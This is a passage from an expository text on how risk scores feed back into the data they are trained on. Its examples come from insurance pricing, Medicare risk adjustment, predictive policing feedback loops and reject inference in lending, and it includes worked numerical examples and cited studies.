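Boomhower and Fowlie simulate a market of 2.7 million California houses to estimate what would happen if every insurer used finer wildfire pricing. Compared with a single statewide rate, pricing by small census areas would save the median household about $170 a year. The bill would rise by about $840 at the 95th percentile and by about $2,000 at the 99th.

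Poorer households would tend to lose from finer scores. Per dollar of cover, households in the top 10% of incomes nationally face about half the wildfire risk of those in the bottom 40%. Insurers can also use scores that describe the owner instead of the house. Weill reports in *Pricing Protection* that American homeowners with low credit scores pay 24% more than those with high scores for identical cover. When Washington State banned insurers from using credit information, the link between credit scores and prices weakened considerably.

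A higher price can also lead an owner to make a house safer. Boomhower and Fowlie consider replacing flammable mulch and fencing near the walls, which they assume cuts the chance of losing the house in a fire by 12 percentage points. Under a single statewide rate, almost no owner of a high-risk house would save enough on insurance to justify the work. If insurers set a separate rate for each one-kilometre square, owners would spend $1.7 billion on the work, and the present value of expected losses would fall from $21.1 billion to $17.8 billion.

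That is a net gain of $1.6 billion, but it assumes that owners respond to every worthwhile saving and that insurers reward the work in full, which in practice they don't. The calculation also leaves out the protection that one owner's work gives the neighbours. Most of the expected loss remains because it comes from many houses whose individual risk is too small to justify the cost of the work.

### Flood insurance after 2021

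Finer pricing can also fail because people won't or can't pay the new price. The National Flood Insurance Program, run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), sells most American flood insurance. It used to set prices largely by broad flood zones. In October 2021 it began pricing new policies on each property's own risk, and in April 2022 it extended the method to renewals. The law limits increases to 18% a year for most existing customers.

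Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the median premium was $689 in December 2022 and would have to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk. GAO, the congressional audit office, estimated that 95% of policies would not reach full-risk prices until 2037, leaving a shortfall of $27 billion.

Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, compared zip codes facing large price increases with those facing increases of 8% or less. By October 2024, the number of new policies had fallen by 11% to 39% relative to the comparison group, with the largest fall where full-risk prices were more than 94% above the old ones. Existing policies fell by 5% to 13%, and the decline had not levelled off. In the areas with the steepest price increases, new policies fell by 60% in the poorest quarter of zip codes and by 32% in the richest.

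Some customers who stayed bought less protection. In *To Improve Is to Change?*, Ortega and Petkov (2024) followed individual policies and found that the reform raised the average deductible by 8%. Exit rose by 3 percentage points inside the official flood zone and by almost 4 outside it, and the programme's revenue fell by 3.7%. In their theory, people overcharged under the old prices should have joined once prices matched risk, but entry also fell.

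Enrolment has continued to fall. The programme had nearly 4.7 million policies in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). By the end of May 2026 it had 4.52 million, with $4.43 billion in premiums, or about $980 per policy (Clark, *State of the Flood Insurance Market*, 2026). Private insurers have replaced some of this cover. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, counted 683,000 private policies at the end of 2025 but warns that a reporting error probably omitted another 100,000 (*Private Flood Insurance Data*, 2026).

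In a letter to FEMA, Senator Cassidy (2026) argued that these departures concentrate risk and put more upward pressure on premiums. That happens in a pool with a single price, but the argument applies less directly to a pool that prices each property separately. If each premium covered its property's expected loss, departures would raise the remaining premiums only through shared costs, such as interest on the programme's debt of more than $22 billion. Many policies are still underpriced, and losing one of those could improve the programme's finances. Feedback was also weak after the earlier flood-price reforms.

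A better-informed private rival is a more serious threat to the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) warns that private insurers may take the profitable, lower-risk policies, while the federal programme cannot refuse a property for being risky. GAO (2026) reports that properties with repeated flood claims and no protective work make up about 2.5% of the programme's policies but 48% of its claims by value. The programme is in the same position as insurer A, except that it cannot leave the market.

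### Drivers who know they are being watched

Car insurers can learn more about drivers by monitoring them, but monitoring also changes how they drive. Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) studies a large American insurer that offered customers possible discounts if they agreed to short-term monitoring. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them.

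An insurer that trained its model only on data from the monitoring period would confuse these effects. Suppose a driver normally has a 10% yearly chance of a claim, and monitoring cuts it to 7%. If the old habits return when monitoring ends, a price based on 7% will be too low. Drivers who refuse monitoring may pay more without becoming any riskier, because safer drivers leave their group for the monitored plan.

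Jin and Vasserman found that drivers' reluctance to be monitored kept this from continuing until only the worst drivers refused, as it could in theory. They also estimate that forcing the insurer to share its monitoring data would leave consumers worse off, because the insurer would have less reason to offer discounts and collect the data. This qualifies the case for sharing wildfire information, which helps when the information already exists or the public pays for it, but can discourage an insurer from gathering information at its own expense.

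### Medicare's payment scores

Medicare Advantage uses risk scores to set what private insurers receive, not what customers pay. Medicare pays plans more for members with higher scores so that plans have no reason to avoid sick people. Since 2004, the scores have relied heavily on recorded diagnoses. *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) found that after this change, plans enrolled people with higher scores, but these people cost less than others with the same scores. The paper found no evidence that overpayments fell overall.

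A better risk score can increase what a plan gains by selecting cheaper members, because costs vary more among sick people than among healthy people. Suppose half of healthy people cost $3,000 and half cost $5,000, so Medicare pays $4,000 for each. Among people with a serious diagnosis, half cost $5,000 and half cost $35,000, so it pays $20,000 for each. A plan that attracts the cheaper people in each group gains $1,000 on each healthy member and $15,000 on each member with the diagnosis.

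Retraining can then make the overpayment larger, because Medicare fits its formula to the costs of people in the traditional public programme. If 100 people there have the diagnosis, and half cost $5,000 each and half cost $35,000, the average is $20,000. If 25 of the cheaper people leave for a private plan, the average for those who remain rises to $25,000. The refitted formula would pay the plan $25,000 for each of these members, who cost it $5,000 each.

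Plans can also raise the scores. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that a person in the same health would score 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare, because private plans respond strategically by recording more diagnoses. In 2024, Medicare began phasing in a revised formula that excludes many diagnosis codes the old one counted, and it bases 2026 payments entirely on the new formula. Medicare also cuts private plans' scores by 5.9% to allow for heavier recording. Because the cut is uniform, it overpays the plans that record most aggressively and penalises those that record least.

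### Why an insurer's own customers are biased training data

An insurer's claims records cover only the customers who accepted its price and didn't choose a rival. In the wildfire example, suppose A charges $750 and B charges each house its expected loss. A's houses then average $875 in losses, and B's average $375. If both insurers fitted A's simple model to their own claims, they would get these two figures as estimates for the whole class of houses, whose true average is $500. More claims data of the same kind wouldn't bring the estimates closer together.

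Boomhower and colleagues define the winner's curse as the average loss among the customers an insurer wins in a class, minus the average for the whole class. The insurer's records contain only the average for the customers it won. A price based on that average may suit current customers as long as rivals don't change their prices, but it gives little guidance on what would happen if the insurer cut its price or a rival left the market. California long required insurers to justify catastrophe charges with at least 20 years of past claims. Those claims came from customers who had chosen among much older prices.

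A standard statistical correction gives extra weight to the kinds of customers who rarely accept a quote. This works if the recorded features explain who accepts. In this example, acceptance depends on B's score, which isn't in A's files, so the correction gives every house in the class the same weight and the estimate stays at $875. B's prices would help A, because a house that B prices at $900 is probably riskier than one it prices at $400. California publishes its insurers' pricing formulas, but its rules limit how far one insurer can copy another's prices.

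### The price of knowing more

Even a perfectly accurate risk score that every insurer shared would remove some insurance. Before anyone knows who is at high risk, a single price protects people against both the loss itself and the higher premium they would face if they turned out to be high-risk. In *The Crystal Ball Paradox* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026), the economist Justin Sydnor similarly argues that insurance works because neither the insurer nor the customer knows in advance who will have the loss. If an insurer could predict every loss exactly, each customer's premium would equal their future loss.

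This loss is larger when prices differ more. Suppose everyone has £20,000 and the same logarithmic attitude to risk as before, and half the population has expected losses of £1,000 and half £3,000. A single price leaves everyone with £18,000. Separate prices leave people with either £19,000 or £17,000, and before learning which, they would value that gamble the same as a certain £17,972 or so. The loss is about £28 each. If expected losses were £500 and £9,500 instead, it would be about £690. Boomhower and Fowlie show that finer pricing can still be better overall if it leads people to prevent enough damage. Finer pricing does more harm when the people at high risk are also poor.

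Some people who receive a bad score can't buy insurance at any price. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, explains why an insurer might refuse a group instead of charging it more. Suppose people with the same score have chances of losing £1 that are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each person knows their own chance, q. In pounds, each will pay up to q + 0.4q(1 − q) for insurance, where the second term is the value of protection. Someone with a 50% chance will pay up to £0.60, but insuring everyone with at least that risk costs an average of £0.75 per person. Someone with a 90% chance will pay up to £0.936, but the average cost for people with at least that risk is £0.95. The insurer would lose money at every price.

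Hendren tested this idea in American markets for long-term care, disability and life insurance, using surveys that asked older people how likely they thought various events were. People insurers would refuse knew things about their own risks that their recorded features did not show, and generally knew more than people insurers would accept. Hendren found that this private knowledge was enough to explain the refusals. A better score could bring some of these people back into the market if it captured what they know. A score that only identifies the group more reliably could take away cover they had as part of a larger pool.

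Insurers can also use predictions to prevent losses, but in a competitive market they may lose money by doing so. *Risk Design* (Chan, 2026) argues that the best prevention package may attract the people most likely to need it. Suppose a health plan charges £1,500 per member and has 90 members who cost £1,000 each and 10 with diabetes who cost £6,000 each. A programme costing £300 per diabetic member cuts that member's claims by £1,000, so it saves £7,000 on the existing ten. If it also attracts five new diabetic members, each costs £5,300 including the programme, and the plan loses £19,000 on them. The plan would then be £12,000 better off without the programme, even though the programme prevents more in claims than it costs.

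Chan calls the result a risk-design trilemma. Competing plans may have to weaken prevention, give up separate contracts for people with different risks, or subsidise high-risk members. Selection discourages prevention only when high-risk people value it more than others do, and broader cover can encourage prevention by letting insurers keep more of the savings. But if plans leave out preventive services that patients or firms can't buy themselves, society has more avoidable losses.

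## Runaway feedback when the score decides what is observed

Insurers have a claims record for every house they cover, even if those houses are a biased sample. Police records are less complete, because many offences, such as drug possession, enter them only if an officer is there to find them. A force that patrols wherever its records show the most crime will find more crime in those places, which seems to justify the patrols. This loop can become runaway feedback, which drives a model's estimates to an extreme whatever the true crime rates are. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when that happens.

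### An urn for two neighbourhoods

In a simple model, one officer patrols either neighbourhood A or neighbourhood B each day. Balls in an urn represent the force's records, with a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black one for each crime recorded in B. Every morning the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the force's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

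Suppose the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first crime the officer finds is equally likely to be in either place. If it is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next crime found is in A with probability ⅔. After two crimes, the urn is equally likely to hold three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black. Every possible mix remains equally likely, however many crimes the officer finds. In a given run, the share of red balls settles because each new ball changes it less, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

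In general, the final share is a random draw from a Beta(r, k) distribution, where r and k are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The mean of this distribution is the starting share. With 60 red balls and 40 black, the share of days the officer spends in A typically settles within about five percentage points of 60%. If the starting records were uneven only because the force used to patrol A more, the force never discovers that the rates are equal. More records don't help, because they arrive in the same proportions as the patrols. The feedback strength here is exactly 1, so every division of patrols is stable.

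Ensign and colleagues show that if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, all the patrols eventually go to B, even though A has nearly half the crime. With equal patrols, B supplies 11 of every 21 new records, or 52.4%. B then gets slightly more patrols, so it supplies a larger share of the next records, and the shift continues until A gets no patrols.

The theorem gives no time scale, and with rates this close the process is very slow. Ignoring random variation, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour takes nearly 800 years of daily patrols to reach the point where B gets two thirds of them. A force that discards old records shifts its patrols to B much faster. If it has many officers, so that random variation averages out, and retrains every month on the latest month's records alone, the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A rises by 10% a month.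 Starting from an even split, B has 99% of the patrols after 49 months.

### What residents' reports change

Police also learn of crimes from residents, who can report them whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose residents report crimes at the true rates, and the force gives reports and officers' discoveries equal weight. If B's share of patrols is x, its new records are proportional to 0.11x + 0.11, and A's to 0.10(1 − x) + 0.10. The patrols settle where B's share of new records equals x:

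x = 0.11(1 + x) / [0.11(1 + x) + 0.10(2 − x)]

This gives x = 53.6%, compared with a correct share of 52.4%. A can no longer lose all its patrols, because its residents keep reporting crimes. But B has both more crime and more patrols, so officers' discoveries still exaggerate the difference. With rates of 10% and 20%, B gets 73% of the patrols instead of 67%. With equal rates, the error disappears and the share settles at 50% from any starting point, but this offers little reassurance because police forces buy forecasting software to find differences between neighbourhoods.

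Real reports are a less reliable check than this. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, collects evidence that whether a crime is reported depends on both the victims and the police. In one American survey, victims reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. In 26 large cities, a 10% rise in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. After police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls.

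If two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but residents report 60% of it in one and 30% in the other, the urn model eventually sends two thirds of patrols to the first, which matches its share of the reports. The crimes officers discover don't correct this error, because each patrol discovers crime at the same rate in both places, and so discoveries are split in the same proportion as patrols.

### Simulations of Oakland

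Ensign and colleagues built on a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crimes with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

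Lum and Isaac then ran the records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. The algorithm gives each small area a background rate and raises the predicted rate after every recorded crime, by an amount that fades with time. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal. This result reflects bias in the starting records and involves no feedback. To add feedback, they assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those discoveries back into it. The gap between its predictions for targeted and untargeted areas then kept widening. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation can't show how strong the feedback is in practice.

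Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model on the same data. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents first with the area that had the second most, and then with an area chosen at random. They used the recorded incidents to set the starting number of balls for each area, and estimated drug use to set the true rates. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed after every round, so old records lost influence over time, as they do in PredPol. The last column below follows from their formula for equally weighted reports and discoveries.

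| Busiest area compared with | Starting records | Correct share of patrols for busiest area | Share with officers' discoveries only | Share with residents' reports too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest area | 609 and 379 | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Randomly chosen area | 609 and 7 | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

"Correct" here means that each area's share of the patrols matches its share of the crime. A force that wanted to prevent as much crime as possible might divide its patrols differently.

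The convergence to 100% applies to the urn model. Ensign and colleagues also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, retraining it daily on the previous 180 days of data. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

The urn fails because it compares numbers of discovered crimes without allowing for the number of patrols. Suppose the officer goes to A with probability p, and the true rates are λ_A and λ_B. The expected number of new records each day is pλ_A from A and (1 − p)λ_B from B. Now give each record a weight of one divided by the chance that the officer was sent there:

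A: pλ_A / p = λ_A

B: (1 − p)λ_B / (1 − p) = λ_B

Weighting each crime found by the inverse of the share of patrols sent to its neighbourhood cancels the effect of uneven patrolling, so the urn fills in proportion to the true rates. For example, an officer who spends 90 days in A and 10 in B, with a 10% chance of finding a crime each day, will on average find nine crimes in A and one in B. Each crime in A counts as 1/0.9 and the one in B counts as 1/0.1, so both neighbourhoods score 10. Survey statisticians use the same weights when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

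Ensign and colleagues use a version that discards records instead of weighting them. The force keeps a crime found in A with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have gone to B, and keeps a crime found in B with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have gone to A. In the example, this leaves an average of 0.9 records from each place. The method discards most of the data, but the force doesn't need access to the software because it only filters the input. Residents' reports need no filtering if they don't depend on patrols. With this repair, the simulated urns settled at the correct shares, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated noisily around them.

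Both versions require every area to have some chance of a patrol. The simulations met this condition by choosing areas to patrol at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted rates. Real systems usually send officers to a fixed number of top-ranked areas, so the other areas have no chance of a patrol and no discoveries to weight. Even where the chance is small but not zero, a single discovery can dominate the estimate, because a crime found in an area with a 1% chance of a patrol counts as 100 crimes.

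The repair also depends on officers finding crime in proportion to how much there is. Suppose crime is equal in A and B, but officers search people more often in A and find twice as much on each visit. The repaired urn then eventually sends two thirds of patrols to A. This is still better than the unrepaired urn, which would send them all there, but the weights can't correct for bias in how officers search once they arrive.

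Such biases can be large. Isaac cites New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. Some records have even less to do with crime. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, describes forecasting systems built on records from police forces whose histories can include falsified reports and planted evidence. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) points out that the repair suits systems trained on arrests, but current systems also use many other kinds of data.

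### Arrests in Los Angeles

This kind of runaway feedback is hard to confirm or rule out in a real city, because nobody has a complete count of crimes to compare patrols with. The Markup (2021) points out that even the Oakland study did not use predictions that PredPol had issued.

The best-controlled evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each day's map came at random from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The algorithm's count for North Hollywood is adjusted to the same number of days as the analyst's.

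| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst | Arrests in boxes, algorithm | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled or more than doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had much more recorded crime, so arrests per crime stayed level or fell. Arrests across whole divisions hardly changed. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly in the boxes or in the divisions as a whole.

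This is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to the algorithm's did not greatly change whom the police arrested that day, though the study could have missed smaller changes. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, and with about 300 arrests a difference of that size could easily be chance. Because the study compared the algorithm with human analysts, it also could not detect a bias common to both. And if some crimes were recorded only because officers were in the boxes, dividing arrests by recorded crimes obscures part of the patrols' effect.

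The trial could not have detected runaway feedback. The methods alternated within the same division, so a crime recorded because of Monday's patrol could influence Tuesday's map whichever method produced that map. Any feedback that built up over the months would have affected both kinds of day, and comparing them would not have revealed it. A test for feedback would have had to keep each division on one method for a long time.

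The choice of crimes also matters. The Los Angeles algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or offences policed at officers' discretion. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum notes that the Oakland study's data were also a version of the police's crime reports. But a report of a drug crime is much more likely to have started with an officer than a report of a burglary, so the two studies are compatible. The Markup reports that PredPol's founders carried out the Los Angeles arrest study.

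### Patrols that reduce recorded crime

The urn model leaves out deterrence, which can reverse the feedback. If patrols prevent burglaries, a patrolled area has fewer burglary reports, its score falls and the patrols move elsewhere. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured deterrence in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes it forecast, which changed the map boxes that officers received. The software kept calculating boxes the old way in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that they did not receive after it.

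Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic offences rose. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast. This jurisdiction's forecasts used assaults, robberies, thefts and reports of gunfire, so the feedback was probably self-defeating. If it had forecast traffic offences, the feedback could well have been self-reinforcing. The drop in crime that restrains the feedback may also be small in other places. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* reports that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

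The racial gap in arrests widened even where crime fell. For serious violent crimes, arrests of white people dropped without a matching drop in arrests of Black people. For traffic offences, the gap seemed to come from more arrests of Black people. Only Jabri found a racial effect, which may be because Jabri compared boxes with and without the extra patrols, while Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing boxes. Jabri's design depends on the old and new boxes having similar underlying risk, and it measures how patrols affect the records, not how later forecasts respond.

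Researchers now have fewer chances to study the whole loop. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that year, and Oakland followed in January 2021. More recent work on feedback has returned to simulation. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol's method and with hot-spot maps, which mark where past crimes cluster. Both methods created feedback loops. PredPol was more accurate and, on average, less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods. A force that drops its forecasting software and returns to hot-spot maps may therefore keep the loop, and the extra patrols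 will not necessarily go to the neighbourhoods that the Oakland study would suggest.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

Some police scores rate people instead of places. In March 2013 the Chicago police drew up a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people at high risk of being killed. Each person's score counted the homicide victims who had earlier been arrested with that person, and other victims who had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. Commanders received the names with little guidance about what to do.

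*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the next year, those listed were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 39% more likely to have contact with the police and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The study found no statistical link between the extra contact and the extra arrests. Police told the evaluators that after a shooting they had looked through the list for suspects.

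The 2.88 estimate is uncertain. Police arrested nine people on the list for shootings and five in the matched group, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. The evaluators tested several outcomes, and only this one differed significantly. The list was also not random, because police added and removed names using their own information. Matching can adjust for arrest histories and risk scores, but not for that information.

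If the effect is real, it matters for retraining because an arrest for a shooting depends on police attention as well as behaviour. Suppose 400 people on the list and 400 people off it each include 20 who shoot someone during the year. If police solve 60% of the shootings by people on the list and 30% of those by people off it, they arrest 12 people on the list and six off it. A model trained on those arrests would associate being on the list with twice the risk of shooting someone, and a check against arrest records would seem to confirm this.

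The Chicago evaluation could not show whether runaway feedback occurred. It covered one version of the list for one year, and that version's score did not use arrests for shootings. Extra arrests could still have raised some people's scores by linking them to more people who were later killed, but listed people were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall.

### Loans that nobody made

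A lender avoids the urn model's basic mistake because it divides defaults by the number of loans. Lending more to one kind of applicant produces more defaults but doesn't raise the default rate, unless the price or the mix of borrowers changes. But the lender can't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. A police force that corrected the urn model's mistake would have the same problem with places its officers never visit.

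When a score decides which outcomes are observed, some of its errors are corrected and others are permanent. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a score over 0.25. If its model gives a score of 0.15 to a kind of applicant who defaults 40% of the time, the lender makes the loans, records the defaults and corrects the score. If the model gives 0.30 to a kind who would default only 10% of the time, the lender refuses them and never gets the repayment data that would show the score was too high.

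Random variation in defaults turns this into a steady bias. Suppose the lender makes ten loans a year to each of many small groups and scores each group only on its latest year. A group with a true default rate of 10% has a 7% chance of three or more defaults in a year, which would push its score above the lender's cutoff of 0.25 and end its access to loans. After ten years, about half of such groups have been shut out, although all of them would be good customers. Groups with a true rate of 40% are shut out much faster, 83% after one year and 97% after two. The remaining groups are mostly good ones, so the lender's records look excellent. Including older records in the score would slow the loss of good groups but would not bring any back.

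A model that shares information between groups can do better, because good results from one kind of borrower may lower the risk score of a similar kind that the lender has been refusing. It can also do worse if the similarity is misleading.

Missing outcomes are easiest to handle when the recorded features fully explain who got a loan. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, note that this condition fails when staff overrule the score for reasons that aren't in the file. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, but half have a 10% chance of default and half 50%. A loan officer interviews them all and accepts only the safer half. The records then show a 10% default rate for this kind of file, so a model trained on them would accept all 100 applicants, and 30% would default. The lender would lose money, but the new defaults would correct the model's estimate.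 If the officer had accepted the riskier half instead, the model would learn a rate of 50% and refuse all such applicants from then on, so no new outcomes would correct it.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to guess how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. The crudest method records every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another, parcelling, sorts them into bands by score and assigns each band a default rate, usually higher than that of accepted applicants with similar scores. Self-learning fits a model to the accepted applicants, uses it to label the refused applicants with the most confident predictions, adds them to the data and refits the model.

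Testing these methods properly requires the repayment records of people whom the lender would normally refuse, and few lenders have any. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) used records from a German company that made small consumer loans. The company had accepted 39,579 applicants, refused 18,047, and lent to another 1,967 people without scoring them. The default rate was 39% among accepted applicants and 66% in the unscored group.

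The table gives ranking accuracy and squared error. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen defaulter higher than a randomly chosen person who repays, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Squared error is the loss used in earlier examples. The last method in the table is an adjusted form of self-learning that drops some refused applicants and labels the others with a simpler model.

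| Treatment of refused applicants | Ranking accuracy, accepted | Ranking accuracy, unscreened | Squared error, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.7297 | 0.8007 | 0.2092 |
| Label all as defaulters | 0.7332 | 0.6797 | 0.2284 |
| Parcelling | 0.7277 | 0.8041 | 0.1941 |
| Self-learning | 0.7302 | 0.8063 | 0.1838 |
| Adjusted self-learning | 0.7362 | 0.8070 | 0.1799 |

Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter trains the new model to copy the old model's refusals, and replaces the missing evidence about wrongly refused people with false evidence against them. Yet when tested on accepted applicants, the only ones whose repayment most lenders can check, this method looks better than leaving refused applicants out.

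The best method barely improves the ranking. A lender that accepts the safest 30% of applicants would have about 60 fewer defaults per 10,000 loans, out of roughly 2,060. Squared error improves more, by 14%. A model trained only on accepted applicants predicts far too few defaults, and its error of 0.2092 is not much better than the 0.2244 from giving everyone a score of 0.66. Inference therefore improves the level of the scores, which a lender needs to set prices, more than their order.

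These gains may not carry over exactly to the company's ordinary applicants. Even if every refused applicant would have defaulted, the default rate among accepted and refused applicants together would have been only 58%. The unscreened borrowers defaulted at a rate of 66%, so they must have differed from ordinary applicants in some way besides not being screened, perhaps in when they applied.

Accuracy on accepted applicants was also useless for choosing between models. Across 28 versions of self-learning, a model's rank on accepted applicants had almost zero correlation with its rank on unscreened ones. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a substitute measure that needs no repayment records for refused applicants. When a new model replaces some previously accepted applicants with refused ones, the measure checks whether most of the people dropped had defaulted. Its correlation with the true ranking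 was 0.41.

Kozodoi and colleagues (2024) conclude that reject inference has only modest potential and that better evaluation is worth more. Their evaluation method repeatedly assigns possible outcomes to refused applicants, using prior estimates of how likely each is to default, and averages the model's performance over the results. Using it to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. But the lender can't check those prior estimates against its own records, which would be the same whether refused applicants of some kind would default at 15% or at 50%. It would have to find out how such people repaid other lenders, or accept some of them at random and bear the losses.

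## Evidence that scores change outcomes in lending, medicine and schools

A lender that accepted some refused applicants at random would learn how they repay at the interest rate it charged them, but not how many of the defaults that rate had caused. Measuring this outcome effect requires comparing similar people who were treated differently, which researchers have done in lending and in schools. In medicine, proofs and simulations show how the effect could distort a model's measured accuracy.

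### Random interest rates in South Africa

Borrowers who pay higher rates may default more often because the payments are harder to meet, or because safer borrowers turned the loan down. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these explanations with an experiment at a large South African lender that made small loans, usually for four months, to working people with little access to banks. Its normal rates ranged from 7.75% to 11.75% a month, depending on the client's risk category, and three quarters of clients were in the category with the highest rate.

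In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. Each letter offered a randomly chosen interest rate between 3.25% a month and the client's usual rate. About 5,000 people applied, and the lender approved 4,348 of them. Its software showed the rate each client would actually pay only after approval. In a randomly chosen 41% of cases, this rate was lower than the one in the letter.

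Some people therefore agreed to a high rate but paid a low one. Comparing them with people who agreed to the same high rate and paid it isolates the effect of the payments, because both groups accepted the same offer. To isolate selection, they can be compared with people who were offered the low rate in their letters and paid that same rate. The surprise rate cut seems to have had little effect on borrowing decisions, since no approved client turned down the loan and only about 3% of those who got a lower rate changed the amount they borrowed.

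After signing, 47% of borrowers, also chosen at random, learned that they would keep their new rate on further loans for a year if they stayed in good standing. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A one-point difference in rate is one percentage point a month.

| Measure of default | Average | Offered rate one point higher | Charged rate one point higher | Promise of cheaper future loans |
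|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt overdue | 9% | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.5 (0.3) | −1.9 (1.0) |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | +0.2 (0.3) | +0.6 (0.3) | −2.8 (1.1) |
| Loans in collection | 12% | +0.7 (0.5) | +0.1 (0.5) | −2.5 (1.2) |

The charged rate had little clear effect on default. Only the result for months in arrears was even marginally significant, and it implies that cutting the rate by one point would reduce those months by about 3%. The offered rate had no significant effect on any measure of default, so the evidence of selection is weak too. The promise of cheaper future loans had a much larger effect, lowering the three measures by 13% to 21% of their averages, and bigger discounts lowered them more.

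The extra payments were small, which may explain the weak effect of the charged rate. On the typical loan of 1,000 rand, raising the monthly rate by one percentage point adds at most 40 rand over four months, or about 1.3% of a typical borrower's income for one month. The lender's highest normal rate was four percentage points above its lowest. If the effect is proportional, charging the highest rate instead of the lowest would send an extra 0.4% of loans to collection, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.5% to 4.3%. This range is compatible with no effect on collections and with an increase of a third.

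In the hypothetical case of a lender that raised its yearly rate from 12% to 18%, the higher interest could cause 40 extra defaults per 1,000 loans. The South African results don't suggest an effect that large, though a £10,000 loan may burden its borrower more than a 1,000-rand loan did.

The result for future loans matters for risk scoring because a lender that sets prices by repayment history is in effect promising every borrower a cheaper loan next time for repaying this one. If a retrained model gave less weight to repayment history, borrowers would have less reason to repay, and defaults could rise even if current rates stayed the same.

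These borrowers had all repaid the lender before, and its first-time borrowers normally defaulted about twice as often as repeat ones. Adverse selection may be stronger among people new to a lender, and the Chinese online lender that randomised its rates found signs of much stronger adverse selection. Karlan and Zinman could not test this in South Africa, because only one of the 3,000 people the lender wrote to from a purchased mailing list took a loan. The South African experiment also only cut rates, so it gives no direct evidence about rates above the usual level.

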